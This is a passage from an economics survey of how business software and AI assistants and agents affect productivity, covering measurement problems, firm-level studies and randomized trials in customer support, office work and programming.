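In the first two years the company is as productive as ever, but a tenth of what it produces is new processes, which nobody records. By the third year it owns $2 million worth of these processes. If they must earn 20 per cent a year to cover interest and wear, $400,000 of the additional $600,000 in output is the return on that earlier investment. Only $200,000 is a gain in efficiency, but the statistics count the whole $600,000 as one. They also show productivity rising by almost 18 per cent between the second year and the third.

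The error in measured productivity growth falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly tracing a J over time. It disappears once companies invest in intangibles at a steady rate.

A company whose redesign is about to fail would have exactly the same accounts during the first two years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore use share prices to estimate the size of the hidden investment. They infer that unrecorded assets accompany software if investors value companies at more than their recorded assets would cost to replace, and if the excess is larger where companies own more software. This inference depends on share prices being about right. If investors were too enthusiastic about software companies, the hidden assets would look bigger than they are.

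Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the strongest J-curve effects for software and weaker ones for computer hardware. Their corrected level of total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Over those 13 years, the correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The missing productivity is large, but it does not account for the slowdown of 1.5 points a year in output per hour. The correction raises growth before the slowdown as well as after it, because the 11.3 per cent gap had built up by 2004. They found "small but growing" effects for AI, using data from before ChatGPT.

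### The productivity figures for 2026

US productivity is growing quickly again. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official release cited in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew 3.7 per cent while hours barely changed. Quarterly rates vary widely, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

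Some economists think AI is contributing to these figures. When the Bureau first reported productivity growth of 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the forecasting firm Capital Economics wrote that the AI boom seemed to be bringing lasting benefits well beyond the spending on data centres. *Q1 2026* (Fleming, 2026), a review of the first-quarter figures, put trend growth at 2.5 per cent, the strongest since the boom of 1997–2005. Fleming thinks technology companies are contributing importantly to that growth. By 2025, half of the technology companies in the S&P 500 had built AI deeply into their processes, compared with fewer than 6 per cent of the other companies in the index.

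The most suggestive official figure comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's rise was about six percentage points above its average of 7.7 per cent since 2010. If the sector still produces nearly 5 per cent of national output, as it did in 2014, those six points add about 0.3 points to national growth.

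Even that gain may not come from people using AI to work better. Data centres employ few people and contain a lot of equipment, so building more of them raises output per worker through capital deepening. The sector also gains when AI companies sell more computing, whether or not their customers benefit from it.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, thinks the national pickup in productivity growth has little to do with AI. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he compares the years since 2022, when productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year, with 2013–2019, when it grew by 1.3 per cent. Output growth hardly changed, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points. Luck attributes the slowdown to companies keeping more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and working off the surplus since. In the late 1990s,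 by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 per cent a year.

Agents taking over work could also explain fewer hours for the same output. Luck replies that capital growth slowed too, which would be odd during a wave of labour-saving investment, and that the residual was slightly negative. The San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, rose by just 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

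An optimist could answer with the J-curve, since companies reorganizing around AI would look less productive than they are. Luck allows that badly mismeasured intangible capital would change the conclusion. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is already raising measured productivity. If most adopters are still at the bottom of the J-curve, AI is lowering measured productivity, and something else must be raising it.

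The two can be partly reconciled if companies are at different stages of adopting AI, as Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), a report by the Chinese news service Yicai, Furman says that some companies are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, that most have not used it on any scale, and that perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. US productivity has risen by about 14 per cent since 2019. Furman guesses that AI contributed about half a percentage point of that, and he expects growth of about 2.5 per cent a year in future.

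Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that recent gains in labour productivity did not come from total factor productivity, which by his calculation was falling in 2026. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI, but think large and persistent effects are likely. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) barely mentioned AI and attributed the strong figures to solid spending and weak hiring.

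### Why a national series cannot isolate AI

These economists are mostly looking at the same numbers. US productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. AI might have added all 0.7 points. It might have added nothing, if the whole increase came from firms shedding surplus staff, or it might have added a full point while trade barriers took away 0.3. All three possibilities would produce the same statistics. To choose between them, an economist would need to know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which can't be observed.

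A modest effect would also be hard to detect even if nothing else affected productivity. In April 2026 about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks. If firms producing a fifth of national output became 2 per cent more productive over three years, national productivity would be 0.4 per cent higher, or about 0.13 points a year. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, partly because it had revised down hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision is larger than the effect in the example and several times larger than Furman's estimate.

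The count of hours may still be too low. Fleming points out that many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give the Bureau but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records it later uses to correct its estimates. If the corrected figures miss some of these workers, the Bureau divides output by too few hours and overstates the level of productivity. It also overstates growth when the number of missed workers is rising.

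AI also affects national output in ways that don't depend on how well it works. Furman thinks AI has so far been mainly a source of demand, because companies are spending so much on data centres. That spending counts as output in the year the centres are built, even if the agents that later run in them do no useful work.

Comparing industries partly solves the problem, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects both users and non-users of AI, though rarely to the same degree. Luck tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the cutbacks, even when Luck controlled for each AI measure.

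Luck's productivity figures for individual industries end in 2024, when companies were only beginning to use AI agents. The comparison makes it unlikely that AI had raised the productivity of whole industries by then. It cannot rule out large gains at a few companies, because an industry average combines their results with everyone else's.

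## Studies of firms that adopted software and AI

Growth accounting assumes that computers earn a normal return, so it can't show whether they do. Economists can test this with individual companies' records, because some companies own far more computers than others in the same industry. If computers are worth more than they cost, companies with more of them should produce more than their staff, buildings and machinery can explain.

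### How economists estimate the return on computers

The usual method is to estimate a production function, an equation that relates a company's output to its inputs. The most common version is:

**log output = A + (a × log ordinary capital) + (b × log computer capital) + (c × log labour)**

An economist collects these figures for several hundred companies and uses regression to find the values of a, b and c that best fit the data. A stands for total factor productivity. The coefficient b is the percentage by which output rises when computer capital rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same.

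To turn b into a return, the economist compares it with what computers cost. Suppose a company's computers cost it 1 per cent of its output each year in interest and lost value. Ten per cent more computer capital then costs another 0.1 per cent of output. If b is 0.01, the extra computers also add 0.1 per cent to output, which just covers their cost. If b is 0.03, each additional dollar of cost brings three dollars of output.

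Two early studies used data on 60 business units from the early 1980s and found no sign that computers contributed to output, according to a draft of *Computing Productivity* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2000). Their earlier paper, *Paradox Lost?* (1996), used newer and better data on 367 large American companies from 1987 to 1991. It estimated that an additional dollar of computer capital was associated with 81 cents more output every year. If a computer lasts three years, replacing it costs about 33 cents a year for each dollar invested, which leaves 48 cents, still far more than companies earn on most investments.

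The main difficulty with this method is that well-run companies may both buy more software and produce more. Two supermarket chains might have the same number of staff and the same floor space, but one has better managers, who keep the shelves full and also like to buy software. The regression doesn't account for the quality of managers, so its estimate of the gain from computers includes the gain from better management. The same pattern can appear when a company spends some of the profit from a good year on new systems. The 81 cents may therefore overstate what an ordinary company would gain by buying more computers.

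### Why returns grew over longer periods

One partial remedy is to compare each company with its own past. If a supermarket chain's managers were just as good seven years ago, they can't explain its growth since then, so an economist who looks only at changes removes their effect.

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured how much computers added to output at 527 large American companies between 1987 and 1994. Growth in computer capital added about as much to output as the computers cost when measured over one year, and up to five times as much when measured over five to seven years.

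They attribute the difference to changes that companies take years to make around their computers. One of their examples, from a study by Diewert and Smith, is a wholesaler that introduced a computerized stock system and then reorganized how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9 per cent a quarter. It held much less of each product but used the space to carry more products, so its total stock hardly fell and would not have shown the benefit of the system.

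The fivefold return therefore includes the return on other investments made alongside the computers. Suppose a company spends $1 million on computers and $4 million on retraining staff and redesigning their work. If it earns a normal return on the whole $5 million, but the economist's data include only the computers, the computers will appear to earn five times the normal return. The $4 million is the same kind of unrecorded intangible investment that produces the J-curve. A buyer who expects the high return but budgets only for the computers has misunderstood it.

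Errors in the data could also explain part of the pattern. If a survey miscounts a company's computers by 10 per cent, the error can hide a real change of 5 per cent over one year, but it matters much less when the company has tripled its computers over seven years. Random errors push the estimated return towards zero, so the one-year figure may be too low. Comparing a company with its own past also removes only the effect of permanent advantages. A company whose management improved steadily over the seven years could have bought more computers and grown faster without the computers causing the growth.

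These results still changed the debate about the Solow paradox. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review *Beyond Computation* argues that the link between computers and productivity appeared in company records well before national productivity picked up. Company records capture some benefits that national statistics miss, such as faster delivery, when those benefits lead customers to pay more or buy more. Because the records capture these benefits through sales, they also include sales won from competitors.

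### Software and the organization of work

Economists call two investments complementary if each is worth more when a company also makes the other. Suppose new software alone raises a company's output by 2 per cent, letting staff make more of their own decisions raises it by 1 per cent, and doing both raises it by 7 per cent. The extra four points come from the combination. To test for this effect, economists multiply computer capital by a measure of how the company organizes work and include the result as a term in the production function.

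Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for such combinations in detailed records of American companies. They measured organization by asking about teamwork, employee involvement, and whether staff decided the pace and methods of their work. They found that computers, reorganized work, and new products and services complemented one another. Companies that adopted them also tended to employ more skilled workers.

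American banks, for example, reorganized around new technology in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, and personal computers allowed staff on the bank floor to sell mortgages and insurance, which had been the branch manager's job. Banks then cut branch managers and changed the duties of most of the remaining staff. A bank that bought the same machines but kept everyone in the same job would presumably have gained much less.

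Still, these companies' working practices were not randomly assigned. Good managers could have introduced teamwork, bought computers and launched successful products, and the regression would show the same combination.

### American companies in Britain

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) examines why American productivity had grown faster than European productivity since 1995, especially in industries that use computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, even though computers cost about the same on both continents. American companies might have managed their computers better, or they might have benefited from being in America, with its larger market and lighter regulation. To help separate these explanations, the paper looks at American-owned shops, offices and factories in Britain.

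Bloom and colleagues used 21,746 annual observations from official British records for 1995 to 2003. They compared sites owned by American multinationals with sites owned by other multinationals and by British companies, and in their strictest test they compared each site with its own past. In industries that use computers heavily, doubling a site's computer capital was associated with 4.9 per cent higher productivity under American owners and 1.2 per cent under others. In other industries, ownership made no clear difference. They calculated that an American advantage of this size could explain about half of America's lead over Europe in productivity growth between 1995 and 2004.

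Bloom and colleagues looked at British sites that changed owners to check whether American companies had bought sites that already used computers well. Before the takeovers, the sites American companies bought got no more from their computers than the others did. The advantage was not apparent in the first year after a takeover, but it was after two to three years, which fits the idea that the new owners needed time to reorganize.

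The takeover test gives a result in the expected direction, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result. Bloom and colleagues had only 261 observations from before takeovers and 1,006 from after, because many takeovers happened near the start of the period. Much of the comparison is therefore between different sites. If takeovers by American companies made no difference, chance would produce a before-and-after gap at least this large about one time in ten.

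Bloom and colleagues also measured management directly, using a separate survey. In 2006 interviewers telephoned managers at 1,633 companies in seven European countries and asked open questions, such as how the company promoted people. They scored the answers without telling the managers. American-owned companies scored higher on hiring, promoting and rewarding good performers and on dealing with poor ones. After Bloom and colleagues controlled for these scores, most of the American advantage in using computers disappeared. They claim only that companies with these practices get more from computers, not that the practices are better in general.

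### Enterprise software and its go-live dates

Computer capital in these studies includes everything from payroll servers to unused laptops, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about any one product. Economists have occasionally obtained a vendor's sales records. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) uses records of every American licence that the German company SAP sold for its R/3 system between 1986 and 1998. R/3 is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which connects a company's orders, stock, production, accounts and staffing. When a salesperson enters an order, for example, the system can change the production schedule and issue the invoice.

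A typical ERP installation cost about $15 million. Around 60 per cent of that went on setting up and customizing the software, usually with outside consultants. On average, installation took 21 months and benefits began after 31 months.

Hitt and colleagues matched the licences to company accounts and identified about 350 listed companies that had installed R/3. These companies performed better than others on a wide range of financial measures. Their performance and productivity dipped shortly after installation, but investors valued them more highly relative to the replacement cost of their assets. Investors presumably expected the benefits to come later, but Hitt and colleagues had too few years of data after installation to check whether they did.

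The comparison has other weaknesses. The companies without R/3 included users of competing ERP systems, so the comparison would understate R/3's benefit if those systems worked too. The records didn't include how many people in each company used the software, so a small trial could count the same as a full installation. D.J. Wu, one of the three authors, was also his college's liaison with SAP. Above all, companies that chose to spend $15 million on software may already have been doing better than their rivals.

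Sinan Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu addressed that last problem in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (2006). They had records from one large vendor covering 623 American multinationals between 1998 and 2005, showing when each company bought the software and when it went live. Performance should already be high at the time of purchase if successful companies buy more software, but should rise only when people start using it if the software helps.

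Companies' performance was unrelated to buying ERP but was higher once the system went live, which suggests that the software helped. Companies usually install two other products after ERP, one for managing suppliers and one for managing customers, and buyers of these were already performing well when they bought them. Aral and colleagues concluded that companies that gain from their first system go on to buy more, which they call a "virtuous cycle".

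The dates make it less likely that good performance alone explains the result, but other explanations remain. A badly run company might buy an ERP system and abandon it before it goes live. The companies that do go live would then be the more capable ones, and their results would partly reflect that. A company can also postpone a difficult launch until business is good.

The virtuous cycle also makes a vendor's list of loyal customers hard to interpret. If companies buy a second product because the first one worked, the customers with the most products will be the most successful ones, so their success doesn't show what the second product added.

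### Danish records on AI chatbots

Studies of AI can use much more detailed data than Brynjolfsson and Hitt had in the 1990s. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The study linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, so the results didn't depend on workers remembering their pay.

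Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations they studied, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week, but their pay reflected very little of that gain.

The chatbots may still have raised productivity, because the records measure what employers paid for work and not how much work was done. An accountant who finishes an hour early may check another client's books or take a break, and pay and hours stay the same either way. Humlum and Vestergaard also studied tools that assist workers, so their results are limited evidence about agents.

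### What executives report and expect

Researchers can also learn about output by asking the people who run companies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, including the economists Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, did this in *Firm Data on AI*, where nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over three years. They drew samples meant to represent companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, whereas many commercial surveys rely on whoever is willing to answer.

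About 70 per cent of the companies used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, since 0.8 per cent more output from 0.7 per cent fewer people is about 1.5 per cent more output per person. The expected productivity gain is modest, at about half a percentage point a year.

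An executive who answers "no effect" may have missed a small one. A company whose productivity usually moves by several per cent a year would have trouble detecting a gain of half a per cent. The survey is good evidence that most companies had not seen a large change by early 2026. Agents have spread quickly since then, so the survey may be out of date.

### Agents and job postings

The most detailed study of agents so far, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), looks at hiring. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives millions of users access to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens. Borri and colleagues counted a token as agentic if its response ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database. The agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5 per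 cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

OpenRouter's data don't show which companies these users work for, so Borri and colleagues estimated each company's exposure to agents from its share price. A company has high exposure if its shares tended to do well in weeks when agent use grew quickly. They estimated this over 26 weeks at a time, after removing the effect of the overall stock market. They then compared exposure with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed American companies and their subsidiaries.

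Companies with more exposure to AI agents later had lower growth in job postings. One standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between an average company and one more exposed than five in six others, was associated with 2.1 per cent lower growth over six months and 3.2 per cent over nine. Exposure to AI in general made no clear difference once Borri and colleagues accounted for exposure to agents.

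They also looked at what happened after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's exposure just before the release so that later changes in share prices couldn't affect it. In the earlier months, companies with high and low exposure did not differ significantly in their postings. Over the six months after the release, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7 per cent lower growth in postings, give or take about three points. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages didn't decline.

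The timing makes it harder to attribute the result to a decline that was already under way. But anything else that hurt hiring at the high-exposure companies from October 2025 would produce the same pattern. Exposure is also only a loose guide to which companies use agents. About 5.5 per cent of companies mentioned agents in their official filings in a typical six-month period, and a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised that share by only 1.4 percentage points. A company's shares may rise with the use of agents because it uses them, because it sells something to companies that do, or because investors expect it to benefit.

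Another recent study seems to point the other way. Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, describes research by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs on nearly 22,000 American companies. Those that spent the most on AI increased their white-collar staff by 10.2 per cent in the two years after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12 per cent. Companies that spent less showed no significant change compared with a control group. Solis, who works for the software vendor ServiceNow, notes that almost all of the increase was in the technology sector and that the companies that grew most tended to be small and backed by venture capital. Such companies may buy AI and hire people at the same time because they have just raised money.

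The two studies can both be right, since one covers companies large enough to be listed on a stock exchange and the other includes many start-ups. Effects also vary among workers at the same company. Solis cites an August 2026 update of Stanford research, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had followed that of their less exposed peers. Borri and colleagues cite Hampole, Papanikolaou and others, who found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that companies using it offset much of the loss by growing and moving people to other tasks.

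### Fewer staff and higher productivity

None of these hiring results shows whether AI made companies more productive. The table shows three possible outcomes for an invented company with 1,000 employees after it adopts an agent.

| | Employees | Annual output | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 1,000 | $200 million | $200,000 |
| The agent replaces some staff | 960 | $200 million | $208,333 |
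| The company loses customers | 960 | $192 million | $200,000 |
| The company expands | 1,100 | $231 million | $210,000 |

The company employs 4 per cent fewer people in two of the cases, but its productivity rises in only one of them. Productivity rises most when the company hires. An economist needs data on both output and employment to tell the cases apart, but Borri and colleagues had only job postings, which don't show the number of employees. A company that advertises fewer jobs might be shrinking, or its staff might be leaving less often.

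Share prices measure the profit that investors expect rather than productivity. Borri and colleagues cite Eisfeldt, Schubert and others, who found that companies whose employees did more work of the kind generative AI can do gained value after ChatGPT's release. They also cite Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of Cowork Plugins. Investors may have expected the first group to save on labour and the second to face new competition. If agents make a product so cheap to copy that its price collapses, the company that makes it can lose most of its value even while its staff become more productive.

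### What an average return means for one buyer

The older studies give good reason to believe that business software has paid off on average. They cover different periods and countries and use different methods, and their results for ERP go-live dates and American-owned sites are hard to explain by good management alone. Nobody has yet shown a comparable gain in companies' output from AI agents, partly because agents have been in wide use for little more than a year.

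A buyer can learn less from an average return than it might expect, because returns can vary widely between firms. Suppose 300 companies install the same software. A hundred of them reorganize around it and raise their output by 9 per cent, a hundred see no change, and a hundred disrupt their work and lose 3 per cent. With enough data, an economist could firmly establish the average gain of 2 per cent, even though two-thirds of the buyers gained nothing or lost money. The British results suggest that real differences can be this large, since the same increase in computer capital was associated with four times as much extra productivity under American owners as under others.

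A company also cannot easily use the production-function method on itself. If its sales normally rise or fall by 10 per cent a year, it cannot distinguish a 2 per cent gain from new software from the other changes. Economists can detect such a gain only because they study hundreds of companies, and good and bad luck roughly cancel out across them.

ERP customers spent more on setting up the software than on the software itself and waited two and a half years for benefits. If agents require similar setup and time, a company that pays only the subscription and judges the agent after six months is unlikely to see the average return, and a poor result at that point wouldn't prove that the agent was a bad investment.

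## Experiments with AI that assists workers

Studies of firms leave some doubt about what software caused, because companies choose whether to buy it. An experiment removes most of that doubt by assigning the software at random. Researchers have run such experiments with customer service staff, office workers, consultants and programmers. Most tested tools that assist workers, and many used AI models from 2023 or 2024 that were far weaker than today's.

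### What random assignment measures

Suppose a company with 1,000 support employees gives an AI assistant to 500 of them, chosen at random. The two halves will have about the same mix of quick and slow workers and will receive about the same mix of cases. If workers with the assistant then close an average of 5.5 cases an hour and the others close 5, the assistant has probably raised output by about 10 per cent. The company can use the second half's output to estimate how the first half would have done without the assistant. This gives the average effect for the group, but the company still doesn't know how any single employee would have done otherwise.

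One half could still get more of the good workers by chance, so researchers report a range around each estimate. The range narrows as they add more people. If it includes zero, the assistant may have had no effect.

Employees don't always use the software they receive, and those who do may be unusually keen or need more help than most, so comparing users with non-users would bring back the bias that random assignment removed. Researchers instead compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, and scale the result up to account for how much people used the tool. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Access to an AI assistant cut the time employees took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 per cent. On an average day, employees used its suggestions in about 29 per cent of their chats, which implies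 a cut of roughly 28 per cent in those chats. A company that buys a licence for every employee should use the smaller figure to calculate its return, because it pays for the licences whether or not employees use them.

### Customer support

In the best-known study of AI in customer support, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a large support operation that introduced an AI assistant in stages. They compared employees who received it early with colleagues who were still waiting for it. Such a comparison is almost as reliable as one based on random assignment if the order of the rollout is unrelated to employees' performance. If managers start with teams that are already improving, the estimated effect of the software includes that improvement.

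Employees with the AI assistant resolved about 14 per cent more issues an hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Less skilled employees gained about 30 per cent, while the most skilled gained little or nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant passed the best employees' habits on to the others, which would explain why the best benefited least.

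Alibaba's trial assigned employees at random and found a smaller gain. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave 2,895 support employees an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution, while 3,045 others worked without it. Employees could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Alibaba tested an autonomous agent in a separate trial. Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1 per cent, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers rated the service slightly higher, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But access did not change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 per cent of chats.

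Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant didn't change Alibaba's rules on which refunds and exchanges an employee may offer. It helped employees understand the problem sooner and answer faster, which customers liked. This raised satisfaction scores but not the number of problems solved, so a company that counted only solved problems would have missed the benefit. The difference from the 14 per cent in the earlier study is unsurprising, because that study covered technical support for businesses, where conversations are longer and more complex and a good suggestion can save more time.

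Ni and colleagues also divided employees into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest, where repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. The top employees seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats while using the assistant, leaving each customer waiting longer.

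The results by group, including the harm to top performers, are less certain than the small average benefit. Employees with unusually bad ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, and those with unusually good ratings tend to do worse, with or without AI. Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of the control group should remove this effect, but the five results average about 0.16 points, almost four times the overall gain of 0.04. This is hard to explain unless the low-rated employees worked far fewer days. All the participants had also been in the job for less than a year, so the trial provides little evidence about more experienced workers.

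### Hours saved in the office

Microsoft ran a much broader trial of its Copilot assistant, which drafts emails, summarises meetings and answers questions about documents. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large companies for six months, between September 2023 and October 2024. The companies gave Copilot to a random half of the workers. Microsoft's software recorded what they did, but not what they wrote.

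| Weekly average per worker | Before the trial | Change with access to Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on email | 11.65 | −1.29 |
| Hours in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 | +1.44 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.56 | −0.10 |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 |

Only the first two changes are clearly different from zero. Workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved more time on email, about 3.6 hours a week. Microsoft's measure of email time may exaggerate the saving a little. A session ended only when the worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another email, so shorter gaps probably counted as email time. Workers with Copilot dealt with their email in fewer sittings, which would leave fewer gaps to count.

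The saving of 1.29 hours a week is about 15 minutes per working day. At the wage and licence price in the earlier worked example, a vendor could claim a return of over 700 per cent. Yet workers answered about as many emails, sat in as many meetings and finished about as many documents as before. They may have spent the extra hours without email on better documents, analysis or conversations with customers, none of which the software recorded, or they may have done little of value with them. The trial's figures for documents finished are compatible with anything from a 2 per cent fall to a 10 per cent rise, so they don't rule out a modest gain.

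Dillon and colleagues think output changed little because workers could change how they handled their own email but not how their colleagues worked. A worker can't shorten a meeting alone, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. This fits older evidence that software raises productivity when companies reorganise around it. Workers with more Copilot users around them changed no more than others did, but this was a weak test because even in that group, on average, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had the tool.

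### Speed and correctness in professional tasks

Researchers can observe output directly if they set the task themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform. Some worked without AI, and others received one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the work. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece and a $15 bonus if the graders judged it good. Across all tasks, AI raised basic earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute and also raised grades.

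The gain depended on the kind of task. AI added $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing, but only $0.18 on tasks that involve several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. If AI made no difference to these multi-step tasks, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time. Merali calls these tasks agentic, but participants used ordinary chatbots with little access to other tools, so they had to do most of the steps in the software themselves. The result is a fair measure of what a chatbot adds to such work, but it does not show how an agent that can operate the spreadsheet would perform.

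Earnings per minute can also exaggerate the time saved. If two people are each paid $15 for a task and take 25 minutes, they earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, they use the same total time but average $1.67 a minute. Merali reports an average of about 26 minutes per task for all participants and about 25 for those without AI. These rounded figures suggest that a minority of very fast workers produced much of the gain, and that an employer paying by the hour might have saved far less than the 81 per cent gain implies.

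AI can make work faster but worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 per cent of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60 per cent got it right. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that the AI saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred consultants, so it saved time overall only if finding and correcting a wrong answer later took less than 47 minutes. In business, a wrong recommendation would usually cost much more than 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

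### Programmers at work

Researchers have run more experiments on programming than on any other occupation. In the largest, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Among the 4,867 developers studied, those with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, although *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) notes that results differed considerably between the experiments at the three companies. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain came mostly from junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

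A count of completed tasks can rise without more work getting done. If a developer used to submit a new feature as one change and now submits it as three smaller ones, the count triples. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that avoids this problem by defining the tasks before anyone knows whether AI will be available.

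METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as errors to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. It paid them $150 an hour. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

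Across 246 tasks, AI increased the developers' working time by 19 per cent. They had expected AI to reduce it by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed AI had reduced it by 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten, which the developers knew well and the AI did not. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have helped.

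The developers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up, even though they had recorded their own hours for each task. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to correct that impression. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel shorter. Their error was larger than most of the gains that companies hope to find by asking their staff.

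The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers. Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that AI added 19 per cent to the time for a typical task but 24 per cent to the total hours, because tasks with AI varied more in length. A more cautious statistical method gives a range for the 19 per cent that just includes zero but still excludes the 20 per cent saving that the developers believed in. Lijo also calculated that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of the tasks, so the slower average doesn't mean that AI never helped. The trial's data can't narrow this range because the developers did each task only once.

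### The spread of results in programming

METR's result looks less odd beside the other evidence. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers, most of them randomised. The studies used different measures, such as minutes, lines of code or batches of submitted code, so the meta-analysis divided each effect by the normal variation between people or projects. The average effect was 0.33 on this scale, which would lift a middling programmer above about 63 per cent of those working without AI.

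| Setting | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 |
| Companies | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 |
| All studies | 0.33 |

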